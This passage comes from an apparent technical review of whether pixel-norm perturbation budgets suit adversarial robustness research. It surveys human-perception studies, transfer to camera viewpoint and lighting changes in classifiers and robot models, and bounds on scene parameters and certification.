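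Tramèr and colleagues also argue that robust training makes this failure worse. On the L0 images that people had relabelled, an ordinary network agreed with the new label 80 per cent of the time, and five robust networks 27 to 58 per cent. On the L-infinity images at 0.3, the ordinary network agreed 33 per cent of the time and the robust ones 0 to 19 per cent. This comparison depends heavily on the choice of ordinary network. The one in the earlier paper agreed only 54 and 0 per cent of the time, no better than some of the robust networks. Better evidence comes from a series of networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained with L-infinity budgets from 0 to 0.4, which agreed with people less often as the training budget grew.

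MNIST is an extreme case because its budgets are large. The digits are almost pure black and white, and a budget of 0.4 lets an existing stroke fade from 1 to 0.6 while a new one appears at 0.4. With a budget of 0.5, the ball around every digit would include the same uniform grey image, so no useful classifier could be robust. The reference budget of 4/255 is about 25 times smaller than 0.4 and leaves far less room to redraw anything.

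### Photographs at ordinary budgets

Tramèr and colleagues give two examples from ImageNet. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changed one photograph by an L2 distance of 19, and replacing a hermit crab with a strawberry changed another by 22. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible. Both edits are more than six times as large as the reference budget of 3, so they don't show that the reference ball contains an image with a different label.

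A small L2 change can be enough to erase a small object or change its color. Suppose a distant traffic light covers 3 by 3 pixels of the reference image. Changing its red, green and blue values from (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) turns it from red to green. This changes two channels by 0.7 in each of nine pixels, so the L2 change is 0.7 × √18 ≈ 2.97, just inside the L2 ball. A system that reads traffic lights should change its answer, but robustness throughout the ball requires it to keep the old one. The L-infinity ball excludes this edit by a wide margin.

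An L-infinity ball of ordinary size can also include images with a different label. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network that correctly classified a then-record 73.71 per cent of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack at the standard 8/255. The attack succeeded on the other 2,629. Three team members and OpenAI's GPT-4, which can read images, then labelled the altered versions.

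An altered image counted as invalid unless at least two of the four raters, or one confident human rater, gave the original label. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39 per cent of these, most of the human raters chose the same wrong category as the network. The others showed no clear object. If people would have labelled the remaining 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be about 90 per cent, so a network as accurate as a person could not score 100 per cent.

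The study used only three raters, who were not very independent because they belonged to the research team, and objects in 32 by 32 images are easy to blur beyond recognition. But the attack was designed to fool a network, not people, and it produced only one altered version of each image. A search aimed at human viewers might find images with a different label in more of the balls. RobustBench assumes the correct label stays the same throughout each ball, and this study is fairly strong evidence that this is false for some CIFAR-10 images.

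### How people judge the size of a change

People might still judge the size of a change by some pixel norm, even if the usual budgets are too large. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* by looking for the smallest change that people notice. They also surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms to limit attacks. About half of the 27 did so because earlier papers had, and most of the others gave no reason or assumed without evidence that the norms match perception.

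Their experiment used photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each altered in ten ways. Participants pressed a key to strengthen a change step by step and stopped when the picture first looked different from the original. Of 68 participants, 42 passed the attention checks. If people judged changes by some p-norm, all the just-noticeable versions of a photograph should lie at the same distance from it under that norm.

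If 288 pixel values each change by an amount a, the p-norm of the change is a × 288^(1/p), wherever those values are in the picture. No p-norm can therefore explain why people notice changes to some sets of 288 values at a smaller a than others. With the cat, the median participant noticed a change to scattered red values at a = 62, on a scale from 0 to 255, but noticed a change around the eyes at a = 37.

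The panda picture gave another result that no p-norm predicts. Participants needed a median change of 6 to notice a difference in a central square, but 9.5 when the whole picture changed, even though changing more values by the same amount never lowers a p-norm. Sen and colleagues suspect that the square's border stood out against the black and white fur.

To find which measure came closest, they calculated how much each measure's distances for the just-noticeable images varied, after dividing by the photograph's distance from black. Distances varied least under the L3 norm, the cube root of the summed cubes of the absolute changes. It did better than the other pixel norms, SSIM, distances between a network's internal features, and earth mover's distance, which measures how far brightness values must shift to turn one image's distribution of values into the other's. But even the L3 distances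 varied considerably, and the ranking comes from only three photographs.

People can also notice a change and still see the same object, as when a cat's eyes become redder. This study is therefore evidence that norm balls match visual similarity poorly, but weaker evidence about whether they match meaning. SSIM can miss changes in meaning. When Sharif and colleagues swapped the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig, the edited photograph scored 0.95 against the original, higher than the 0.87 for a copy with random noise.

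Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal (2021), in *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, asked people whether photographs of faces had been digitally altered. They concluded that L2 is a poor measure because detection did not rise linearly with it. That alone is not a serious objection, since a budget only has to rank changes in the right order, but their figures also suggest that L2 ranks some changes wrongly. The majority verdict was right for 82 per cent of images from an attack that changed the faces by 9.1 in L2 on average, but for only 60 per cent from an attack that changed them by 10.0. Each figure comes from 100 images, so part of the gap may be chance.

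### Small changes that shift what people see

Gaziv and colleagues found that some fairly small pixel changes strongly affect people, although critics of norm balls sometimes call such changes meaningless because they don't correspond to anything in front of the camera. The team used adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks to design changes to photographs, then showed each picture for a fifth of a second to people who chose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab.

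At an L2 budget of 30, people put images altered using a network trained at a budget of 3 in a different category from the original about 90 per cent of the time. When the changes targeted a particular category, people chose it 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 11 per cent for guessing. Changes of the same size designed with an ordinary network had almost no effect. Blending in a photograph from the target category also had almost no effect, because a budget of 30 covers less than a quarter of the typical distance between two photographs. Varying the viewing time between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference.

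These changes are ten times the reference budget. The chosen category made up more than 10 per cent of answers only once the budget reached about 9, so the results don't show that an L2 ball of radius 3 contains many images that people would put in another category. *L-WISE* (2024), a later paper, describes the features that appear in such pictures as "hallucinations" of objects that were never in front of the camera. It also uses small changes for the opposite purpose, to make a photograph a clearer example of its true category for human viewers.

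Much smaller changes have a weaker effect. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) used L-infinity budgets from 2/255 to 16/255, a range that includes the reference budget. In one experiment, 396 people saw two nearly identical versions of a photograph and chose, with no time limit, which looked more like, for example, a cat. One version had a change designed to make networks see a cat, and the other had the same change flipped from left to right. People chose the first version slightly more often than chance, with a bias of 0.05 to 0.07 that grew with the budget. Flipping a change doesn't alter any of its norms, so size cannot explain the preference. But the photograph showed something other than a cat, and a slight preference in a forced choice does not mean that people saw one.

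Robust networks can find directions in pixel space that matter to people, but their boundaries between categories differ from people's. Reznik and colleagues used a generator to make 1,008 images on which pairs of their four robust networks disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each network matched people's choices about half the time, but the average had to be 50 per cent because exactly one network in each pair could agree with a given choice. A better test used 17 other robust networks that had played no part in making the images. They agreed with people 67.3 per cent of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time.

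A norm ball can therefore contain meaningful changes to an image, even though its definition doesn't take meaning into account. A ball of radius 30 around a photograph can include random noise that people ignore, the view after a 1-degree turn of the camera, and a version that most people would call a different animal. Shrinking the radius to 3 excludes the camera turn and most of the changes that alter the category, but the ball can still include a version in which a small red light has turned green.

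## Whether robustness inside the ball carries over

A norm ball leaves out most changes of viewpoint and lighting, but training inside it might still help with them. A network that learns to ignore small pixel changes may come to rely on features, such as an object's overall shape, that also survive a turn of the camera. To test this, researchers need to train similar networks with and without the norm ball, then compare them on images outside it. Many of the best-known failures under new viewpoints and lighting come from networks without norm-ball training, so they show that these changes are hard for networks to handle, but not whether such training would have helped.

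### A program that is robust only inside the ball

Robustness inside a ball does not guarantee anything outside it. For example, the narrow bar from the camera calculations is 10 pixels wide and 100 tall, with a value of 0.75 against a background of 0.25. A simple program averages the 3,000 numbers where the bar stands in the reference image and outputs "bar" if the average is above 0.5.

Inside the L-infinity ball, no number can change by more than 4/255, so the average can change by at most 0.016. Inside the L2 ball, the average changes most when a perturbation of norm 3 is spread evenly over those 3,000 numbers, so it can change by at most 3/√3,000 ≈ 0.055. The average starts at 0.75 and therefore stays above 0.69, so the program provably gives the same answer throughout both balls.

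If the camera turns by 1.2 degrees, the bar moves 5 pixels, so half of it leaves the region and the average drops to 0.5. If the camera turns slightly further, the program outputs "no bar", although the bar is still clearly visible.

Trained networks use many features instead of one fixed template, so they may do better than this program, but finding out how much better requires experiments.

### Rotations and shifts

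*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) compared ordinary networks with L-infinity-trained ones on rotated and shifted images. It allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image, or 3 pixels for MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. Rolling a camera about its line of sight rotates the picture, and turning it sideways roughly shifts the picture. With a 50-degree field of view, a 3-pixel shift in a CIFAR-10 image corresponds to a turn of about 5 degrees.

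In one test they altered each image at random. In a harder test they tried all 775 combinations of 31 rotation angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts. They counted an image as correct in the harder test only if the network classified every version correctly. The table gives the percentage of correct images.

| Data and training | Unaltered | Random change | Worst change in the grid |
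|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3 | 94.2 | 26.0 |
| MNIST, L-infinity | 98.7 | 88.0 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6 | 60.9 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 80.2 | 58.3 | 6.0 |

On MNIST, norm-ball training made the network much worse at the harder test. Shifts seem to account for most of the drop. With only shifts in the grid, the ordinary network scored 89.8 per cent and the L-infinity-trained one 34.1, while with only rotations they scored 71.0 and 72.0.

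On CIFAR-10, the L-infinity-trained network did slightly better than the ordinary network in the grid test, but its accuracy was still only 6 per cent. Random changes lowered its accuracy by 22 percentage points, compared with 32 for the ordinary network. But its accuracy on unaltered images was 12 points lower, so it still classified fewer of the randomly altered images correctly.

Engstrom and colleagues concluded that robustness to pixel changes and robustness to rotations and shifts are largely "orthogonal", or unrelated. That fits the CIFAR-10 results, but the MNIST results were worse than it suggests. The networks could learn the task, because when the team trained the same designs on rotated and shifted images, choosing the worst of ten random versions at each step, the grid scores rose to 97.3 per cent on MNIST and 69.2 per cent on CIFAR-10.

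They also tested an ordinary network on ImageNet, and its accuracy fell from 76.0 to 31.4 per cent in the grid test. They did not test an L-infinity-trained network there, so the ImageNet result shows only that rotations and shifts are hard for an ordinary network.

### Real objects from new angles

Moving a camera around an object reveals its sides, which rotating or shifting a flat image can't do. To test real changes of viewpoint, Ho, Leung and colleagues, in *Catastrophic Child’s Play* (2019), flew a drone around 460 objects in 23 ImageNet categories. The drone hovered at eight positions around each object and took 30 photographs at each position, for a total of 110,400. Photographs from the same position differ by small camera movements and some blur, which the team called camera shake, while those from different positions show the object in different poses.

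The team asked online workers to check that the changes preserved meaning. Each worker saw a photograph for 0.75 seconds, counted some coloured dots as a distraction, and then saw a second photograph for 0.75 seconds. Workers judged that 91.6 per cent of the camera-shake pairs and 81.5 per cent of the new-pose pairs showed the same object. The team tested the networks only on pairs that passed this check.

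Ho and colleagues then tested three networks, AlexNet, ResNet34 and VGG16, with and without several defences. Three of the defences train on images altered by following the gradient of the loss, as adversarial training does. FGSM takes one step, IFGSM takes several, and ENS uses altered images from other networks. The table gives the percentage of photographs recognised, averaged over the three networks. The rows for gradient-based training are also averaged over the three methods.

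| Training images | Defence | Camera shake | New pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | none | 73.7 | 47.2 |
| ImageNet | gradient-based | 73.5 | 47.5 |
| Drone, frontal views | none | 82.0 | 63.7 |
| Drone, frontal views | gradient-based | 83.7 | 58.2 |
| Drone, all views | none | 87.1 | 79.1 |
| Drone, all views | gradient-based | 82.8 | 72.3 |

With ImageNet photographs, gradient-based training made almost no difference on average, although FGSM raised the score for new poses from 47.2 to 49.2 and ENS raised the score for camera shake from 73.7 to 75.7. Once the training images included every view, all three methods lowered both scores. Ho and colleagues suggest that altered images mostly lie at the edge of the set of natural images, so they add little once real photographs cover the relevant variation.

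This experiment is closer to the camera example than image rotation is, but it used single-step adversarial training, which usually protects a network less well than projected gradient descent, even inside the ball. The results therefore don't rule out a benefit from stronger training.

### Coarse and fine changes

Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Distributional Robustness*, used networks with stronger training and got a more mixed result. They altered images with BigGAN, a generator that builds a picture through a series of layers. Changing the numbers in its early layers alters coarse features, such as an object's shape or setting, while changing those in its late layers alters fine features, such as texture.

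For each image, they searched for a small change to these numbers that made a classifier give a particular wrong label. A person who did not know the experiment's purpose then removed images that no longer showed the original category. The table gives the average size of the successful changes, so a larger number means a more robust classifier. Sizes are comparable only within a column.

| Classifier | All layers | First six (coarse) | Middle six | Last six (fine) |
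|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 4.2 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| ResNet-50, L2-trained | 36 | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity-trained | 35 | 29 | 22 | 102 |
| EfficientNet-B4, ordinary | 36 | 97 | 22 | 24 |

The L-infinity-trained network was trained with a budget of 4/255, the same as the reference budget. It was about 14 times as robust as the ordinary ResNet-50 against fine changes, and the L2-trained network was about 19 times as robust. Both were only about a third as robust as the ordinary network against coarse changes. Dunn and colleagues suggest that norm-ball training stops a network from relying on texture and makes it depend more on coarse features, without making its use of those features reliable. The trained networks may also have done better against fine changes because those changes stay inside the ball or close to it.

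The paper's abstract calls pixel-space adversarial training "counterproductive". The table supports this only for coarse changes. When the search could alter every layer, the two norm-ball-trained networks withstood changes more than eight times as large as the ordinary ResNet-50. EfficientNet did equally well without norm-ball training, but it has a different design and training method, so its result doesn't show how much norm-ball training helps.

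The search also evidently missed some smaller changes, so the sizes are not exact minimums. A search over all layers includes the middle six, so it should never need a larger change than a search over those six alone. Yet for three of the four classifiers the average is larger, such as 36 against 22 for EfficientNet. The missed changes are unlikely to explain a 14-fold difference, but they make the threefold difference for coarse changes less certain.

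Coarse changes include an object's shape and position, but the experiment did not isolate the camera's angle. In a repeat on MNIST, norm-ball training neither helped nor hurt against coarse changes. The three experiments suggest that norm-ball training helps with changes that resemble those in the ball, and that its effect on larger geometric changes ranges from a slight gain to serious harm.

### Lighting and newer networks

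None of these experiments varied the lighting on its own. The nearest evidence is Yin and colleagues' finding, cited by Dunn and colleagues, that networks with norm-ball training did worse than ordinary ones on images with artificial fog and other changes that vary slowly across the picture. Shading also tends to vary slowly across a smooth surface, so norm-ball training could plausibly make a network worse at handling a moved lamp. This remains a guess, because fog differs from a change in lighting.

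Researchers now also apply norm-ball training to CLIP, a family of models that learn to match images with captions. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) compared standard CLIP models with six "robust" ones, which other researchers had fine-tuned on adversarially altered images. One test used ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs that ResNet-50 networks consistently misclassify, although people get about 90 per cent of them right. Another used photographs of objects with misleading words attached, such as a wrong name on a sticker.

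The robust models scored 34.2 per cent on ImageNet-A and 31.6 per cent on the misleading words, below standard CLIP on both. The two groups scored similarly on ordinary ImageNet photographs. These tests don't isolate viewpoint or lighting, and other differences between the two groups of models may have contributed to the results. Still, the tests show that the lack of transfer also occurs beyond the small networks of 2017.

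### Ordinary models and new viewpoints

Most recent tests of viewpoint use models without norm-ball training. In *ViewFool*, Dong and colleagues (2022) reconstructed real objects as neural scene representations (NeRFs), then searched for camera positions from which classifiers failed. They collected these views into ImageNet-V, a test set of about 10,000 images. Its objects all belong to ImageNet categories, but 40 classifiers of varied design did much worse on it than on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

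Because *ViewFool* selects views that mislead classifiers, low scores on ImageNet-V show that such views exist but don't measure how often a photographer would encounter one. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) later built a version of ImageNet-V ten times larger and trained classifiers directly on misleading views.

Robots are a more practical test, because someone may bump a camera or mount it in a slightly different place. Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output movements for a robot. If only the camera moves, the robot arm still has to make the same movements, so the change preserves meaning for this task.

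In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten such models on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks. They moved the outside camera up to twice as far away, moved it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees, or turned it on the spot by 2 to 10 degrees. In separate tests, they changed the colour and direction of the light, the highlights on surfaces, and whether objects cast shadows. The table gives the percentage of tasks that five of the models completed, and the average for all ten.

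| Model | Original set-up | Camera moved | Lighting changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 85.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, outside camera only | 95.3 | 16.8 | 68.2 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 79.6 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 73.0 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 59.1 |
| Average of all ten models | 90.6 | 28.5 | 61.0 |

Fei and colleagues summarise their results as a fall from 95 per cent to below 30 under "modest" changes. Six of the ten models started above 90 per cent, but only three of those fell below 30 when the camera moved. The other three fell to about 58. Moving the camera 75 degrees around the scene or doubling its distance is also not a modest change.

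A second camera explains part of the difference between models. OpenVLA-OFT normally also has a camera on the robot's wrist, which stayed in place in these tests. When the outside view changed, the model's success rate was 59.7 per cent with the wrist camera and 16.8 per cent without it. The wrist camera also helped when the lighting changed. Three models with a wrist camera still completed 43 to 67 per cent of tasks when the team replaced the outside view with a black image.

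π0 tolerated image noise much better than it tolerated camera movement. It lost 15 percentage points when blur and other noise were added to the images, but 78 when the camera was moved. This is only a loose parallel to the transfer experiments, because the noise was not a worst case chosen from a norm ball.

Newer models do better on average, but camera changes remain a weak point. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports 69.7 per cent success on LIBERO-Plus when the camera moves and 98.3 per cent when the lighting changes. *RoboSeed* (October 2026) reports 65.7 per cent for camera changes and 94.9 per cent for lighting changes with another model. *ΔWAM* (October 2026) reports the best overall score in its comparison, 87.8 per cent, but 60.9 per cent for camera changes, where the best competing model reached 75.8. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action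 Models* (2026) completed 9.8 per cent of tasks after camera changes, 78.8 points below its usual score.

Larger camera movements reduce success more. In *AnyCamVLA*, Heo, Woo and colleagues (2026) moved the outside camera by small, medium and large amounts, up to 15 centimetres and 60 degrees. The success rate of π0.5, a successor to π0, was 92.4 per cent for small movements, 72.2 per cent for medium ones and 45.0 per cent for large ones. Success was more sensitive to movement of the wrist camera, and they observed that moving it by 3 centimetres can halve the success rate.

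They then added a program that uses the new camera's images to generate the view from the original position. Given these generated views, the unchanged π0.5 model succeeded in 92.5 per cent of tasks even after large movements of the outside camera. The method requires the positions of both cameras.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, also found that the model's ability to control the robot survives a new viewpoint. π0.5 completed 48.5 per cent of tasks from new viewpoints and 96.2 per cent under new lighting. Rescaling and shifting its visual features, using about 4,000 trainable parameters and one demonstration of each task, raised the score for new viewpoints to 87.1 per cent. Such a small correction would be unlikely to work if the model had to relearn the task, which suggests that a new viewpoint mainly misaligns the visual features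 with the rest of the model.

General-purpose models that take images and text as input also have trouble when the viewpoint changes. *ProgressLM* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) showed such models a robot task as a series of pictures, then asked how far the task had progressed in a new picture, taken from either the same camera position or a different one. The error was higher with a different position for 12 of the 13 existing models in the paper's table. The error score rose from 14.6 to 20.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025), and from 16.8 to 30.9 for the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

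The change of viewpoint made GPT-5's estimates less exact, but GPT-5 put the stages of a task in the right order equally well from both positions, with a rank correlation of 89.4 out of 100 for each. The Qwen model's rank correlation dropped from 83.9 to 50.7. These figures don't show how the stronger models released since then would do.

### Ordinary models and new lighting

The robot tests suggest that ordinary models cope fairly well with typical changes of lighting, but models cope less well with worst-case lighting. In *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested four versions of CLIP on 300 photographs, each with 80 possible labels. They compared a natural-looking pattern of light, an added shadow, and two methods that search for misleading lighting. The table gives the percentage of correct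 answers.

| Lighting | OpenCLIP | Meta-CLIP | EVA-CLIP | OpenAI CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97 | 98 | 98 | 93 |
| Natural pattern | 94 | 97 | 97 | 93 |
| Added shadow | 84 | 82 | 95 | 79 |
| Earlier search method | 46 | 64 | 84 | 51 |
| New search method | 29 | 23 | 36 | 11 |

The natural pattern lowered performance by at most 3 percentage points, while the new search lowered it by 62 to 82. The gap resembles the one between random noise and an adversarially chosen change inside a norm ball. A model can do well under nearly all lighting and still have rare failures that an attacker can find. Average-case tests, such as the robot tests, cannot rule out these failures.

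The altered images also misled larger models that describe pictures, even though the search had not used those models. The quality of their descriptions fell by about 28 per cent for OpenFlamingo and 15 per cent for the larger LLaVA-1.6. None of the models had norm-ball training, so the test cannot show whether such training would have made them more or less vulnerable.

### The case for keeping norm balls

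Defenders of norm balls can accept all of these results and still point out that researchers can search a ball reliably. Inside a ball, gradient-based searches from different starting points tend to reach similar losses. For rotations and shifts, however, Engstrom and colleagues found that the loss has many separate peaks as the angle and shift vary, and a gradient-based search often stops at a low one. On CIFAR-10, such a search left the ordinary network with 62.7 per cent accuracy, while the grid search left it with 2.8 per cent. A researcher who used only the gradient would have greatly overestimated the network's robustness.

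A grid solves this problem when there are three parameters, but a camera has six, and trying five values for each would require 15,625 images per original. Adding nine lighting weights, also with five values each, would raise that to about 30 billion.

A norm ball also makes proof easier. The program that detected the bar computes a weighted sum of pixel values, and for any such sum with weights w, a change δ inside an L-infinity ball obeys

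|w · δ| ≤ ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_n|)

Within an L2 ball of radius ε, a linear score with weights w can change by at most ε times the L2 norm of w. A verification program can compute similar bounds through a network layer by layer. If the bounds on the final scores guarantee that the correct category stays highest, no image in the ball can change the answer. These bounds are often loose in large networks, so a proof can fail even when no image in the ball is misclassified. A comparable proof for a camera movement first needs a way to calculate which images the movement could produce, which depends on the scene.

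Norm balls also describe what some attackers can actually do. Someone who uploads a picture to a website can edit every pixel of the file, and the result doesn't have to be an image a camera could have taken. Such edits still work on recent models. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) report in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* that changing each pixel value by at most 0.05 altered the meaning of at least 93 per cent of the descriptions given by four open models.

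In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued that real attackers rarely have to start from a particular image and keep their changes too small to notice. For example, a vandal could defeat a system that reads stop signs by knocking the sign over. Someone uploading a pirated film can crop it, add a border or change its colours to evade detection, as long as viewers can still follow it. A defence limited to small pixel changes does not protect against any of these attacks.

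This criticism weakens the claim that passing a norm-ball test makes a system secure. Failing the test still matters, because an attacker who can change an image in any way can also change it slightly. The disagreement is about priorities. In Engstrom and colleagues' experiment, norm-ball training lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs by 12 percentage points. That loss may be acceptable where attackers are likely to edit files invisibly, but it is hard to justify for a robot whose main problem is a bumped camera.

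*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a further reason to value a well-defined problem. Researchers have worked on small norm-bounded changes for a decade without solving the problem, even though everyone can agree on what counts as a success. It is harder to tell whether a defence works on newer problems, such as stopping a language model from producing harmful text, because they lack a precise definition of failure. A loosely defined test of robustness to "realistic" changes would have the same difficulty, since teams that used different objects, camera paths and lamps could not compare their scores.

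Invariance attacks show that images in a ball don't always keep the original's correct label. When they all do, a classifier that changes its answer inside the ball has made a real mistake, even if no one would ever produce that image. Keeping the same answer throughout the ball is then necessary for robustness but not sufficient, since the program that looked for the bar does this and still fails when the camera turns.

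Tests of viewpoint and lighting have the same limitation, since a classifier that recognises an object from every angle may still fail when someone edits a few pixels. Dunn and colleagues describe their own tests as necessary but not sufficient. Running each test separately isn't enough either. When Engstrom and colleagues combined L-infinity changes with rotations and shifts, the losses in accuracy roughly added up, so a network that tolerates each change can still fail when both occur in the same image.

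## Bounding the causes of an image instead of its pixels

A norm ball is convenient because an image, a norm and a budget define it completely. Researchers have tried to keep that precision while limiting what produces the pixels instead of the pixels themselves. They bound scene parameters, such as the angle of a head or the direction of a lamp, or the latent code of a generator. A program turns every permitted setting into an image, and those images form the perturbation set.

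Wong and Kolter write such a set as

S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}

where x is the original image, z is a list of numbers, and g is the program that makes the change z describes. The norm ball is the special case in which z has one entry for every pixel value and g simply adds z to x.

### A head that may turn by 10 degrees

Suppose z is the angle of a head in degrees, with zero for the original photograph, and ε is 10. S(x) then contains every view from 10 degrees left to 10 degrees right. These views form a curve in pixel space because only z varies. In the rough model of a head, the nose tip moves 17 pixels by either end of the curve. The movement of the irises alone changes the image by about 11 in L2, more than three times the budget of 3. If g works as intended, the set contains no random noise, no double exposures with two noses, and no photographs of other people.

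The budget is now in degrees, so a person can judge it without knowing about pixel values. An identification system should give the same name to every image in the set, while a pose estimate must stay within, say, 2 degrees of z. A norm ball cannot express the requirement on pose, because it doesn't specify how far the head has turned at each point.

Adding another cause makes the choice of norm matter again, and neither L-infinity nor L2 is obviously right. If z contains a head angle and a lamp angle, each limited to 10 degrees, both can reach their limits at once under an L-infinity norm, but under an L2 norm the lamp can't move at all once the head has turned the full 10 degrees.

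Obtaining g is the harder problem. A single photograph does not record the depth of a face or the parts hidden from the camera, so constructing g requires either a three-dimensional model of the scene or knowledge learned from other images.

### Through a renderer

Liu and colleagues let g be a renderer, a program that computes a picture from a description of a scene. Their parametric norm balls limit changes to the lighting and the object's shape.

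Searching such a set takes one more step than searching a norm ball. Let C be a cost that falls as the classifier moves away from the correct answer, I the image, and U the numbers that describe the lighting. The chain rule gives

∂C/∂U = ∂C/∂I × ∂I/∂U

The first factor is the effect of each pixel on the cost, which an ordinary pixel attack also computes. The second is the effect of each lighting number on each pixel, which comes from the renderer. The search changes U slightly in the direction that lowers C, renders the scene again, and repeats, usually fewer than ten times. Shape adds another link. Moving a surface point V tilts the normals N around it, and the tilt changes the shading:

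∂C/∂V = ∂C/∂I × ∂I/∂N × ∂N/∂V

The renderer assumes matte surfaces, distant light sources and light that bounces only once. It describes the lighting with 49 spherical harmonic coefficients for each colour channel, and each object has more than 10,000 surface points. In one comparison, Liu and colleagues limited the change in each coefficient to 0.1 and the movement of each surface point along each axis to 0.002. Changes chosen to mislead the classifier did so more often than random changes within the same limits.

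Bounding a physical quantity such as shape does not by itself make every change in the set plausible. The limit on shape lets each point move independently, so most shapes in the set have a slightly rough surface, much as most images in a norm ball have faint noise. This roughness can matter a lot, because if two neighbouring points are 0.02 apart, raising one by 0.002 and lowering the other by the same amount tilts the surface between them by about 11 degrees.

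Liu and colleagues did not include the camera's position among the bounded parameters. Their derivatives also ignore changes in which surfaces are visible. This approximation works for shading, but when a camera moves, much of the pixel change comes from edges moving across the image. When they tested their results from other viewpoints, misleading lighting found using one view of an object fooled the classifier from 29.4 per cent of unseen views, and lighting found using five views fooled it from 64.2 per cent. For misleading shapes, the figures were 0.6 and 3.6 per cent.

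They then used misleading lighting for training. They trained five networks on CIFAR-100 in each of three ways and averaged the results for each. The test set contained 500 real photographs of oranges, taken in a laboratory while a projector cast different patterns of light on the fruit.

| Training images | Accuracy on the oranges |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-100 and 100 rendered images, random lighting | 40.4% |
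| CIFAR-100 and 100 rendered images, adversarial lighting | 65.8% |

Most of the gain came from simply adding rendered images, and searching for bad lighting added another 25 points. But the test contained only oranges, so a network that had merely become more likely to answer "orange" would also score well. All three kinds of network stayed about 77 per cent accurate on ordinary CIFAR-100 images, but this is a weak check because 99 of the 100 categories are not oranges. Liu and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. It covers one kind of fruit in one laboratory and includes no network with norm-ball training for comparison.

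### Proofs about a moving camera

A search can find an image that fails, but proving that none fails requires covering every camera angle in a range. Verification programs commonly work out an interval for each pixel value and pass the intervals through the network. For the ideal edge, camera turns between 0 and 1 degree give each pixel value in the affected strip an interval from 0.25 to 0.75. These intervals form a box that contains the shifted edges, but also every other combination of values within the intervals. The network may fail on one of those combinations even if it doesn't fail at any camera angle in the range.

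Splitting the range into small pieces makes the boxes tighter. When a piece spans 0.015 degrees of camera rotation, every view of the edge in it stays within 4/255 of the middle view, so a proof for the L-infinity ball around the middle view covers the whole piece. Such proofs can be combined into a proof about the camera, but the number needed grows quickly. Covering 10 degrees either way takes about 1,340 pieces, and covering the same range in two independent directions takes almost 1.8 million.

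*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) gives a more efficient method. It starts with a formula that links the camera's pose directly to the pixel values. A Lipschitz constant is a limit on how fast a quantity can change. Given this limit for a pixel value, a program can evaluate a few poses and bound the value at all the poses between them. The method was up to 89 per cent faster than earlier work, with bounds up to 7 per cent tighter. It revealed systematic weaknesses to camera motion in networks from VNN-COMP, a competition for verification programs, and further weaknesses in a classifier that recognises runways.

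A homography exactly relates two pictures of a flat surface, or two pictures from a camera that turns without changing position. It suits a runway seen from the air, but not the view around a head, where near and far parts shift by different amounts and new surfaces appear. The paper presents its method as the first formal verification of such transformations among methods that need no complex simulation or learned substitute for the camera. It counts statistical certificates separately.

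One statistical certificate does cover three-dimensional changes of viewpoint. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) introduced ViewRS, which builds on randomised smoothing. In its usual form, randomised smoothing adds random noise to an image many times, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the most common answer has a probability p above one half, that answer cannot change within an L2 distance of

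σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The same result holds if the noise applies to z instead of the pixels. With a standard deviation of 10 degrees of viewpoint and p = 0.9, the radius is 12.8 degrees. It makes no difference how violently the pixels change along the way.

This certificate applies to the majority vote, not to the original classifier's answer on a single picture. Sampling only estimates p, so the guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty. The vote requires pictures of the object from many random viewpoints. A program can rotate a flat photograph by moving its pixels, but according to the paper, one image does not provide the mapping to a new three-dimensional view.

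A detailed reconstruction of the scene can supply those views. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) addresses how to compute everything a camera could see in a scene stored as Gaussian splats, a cloud of soft, coloured blobs fitted to photographs.

### Learning the set from pairs of photographs

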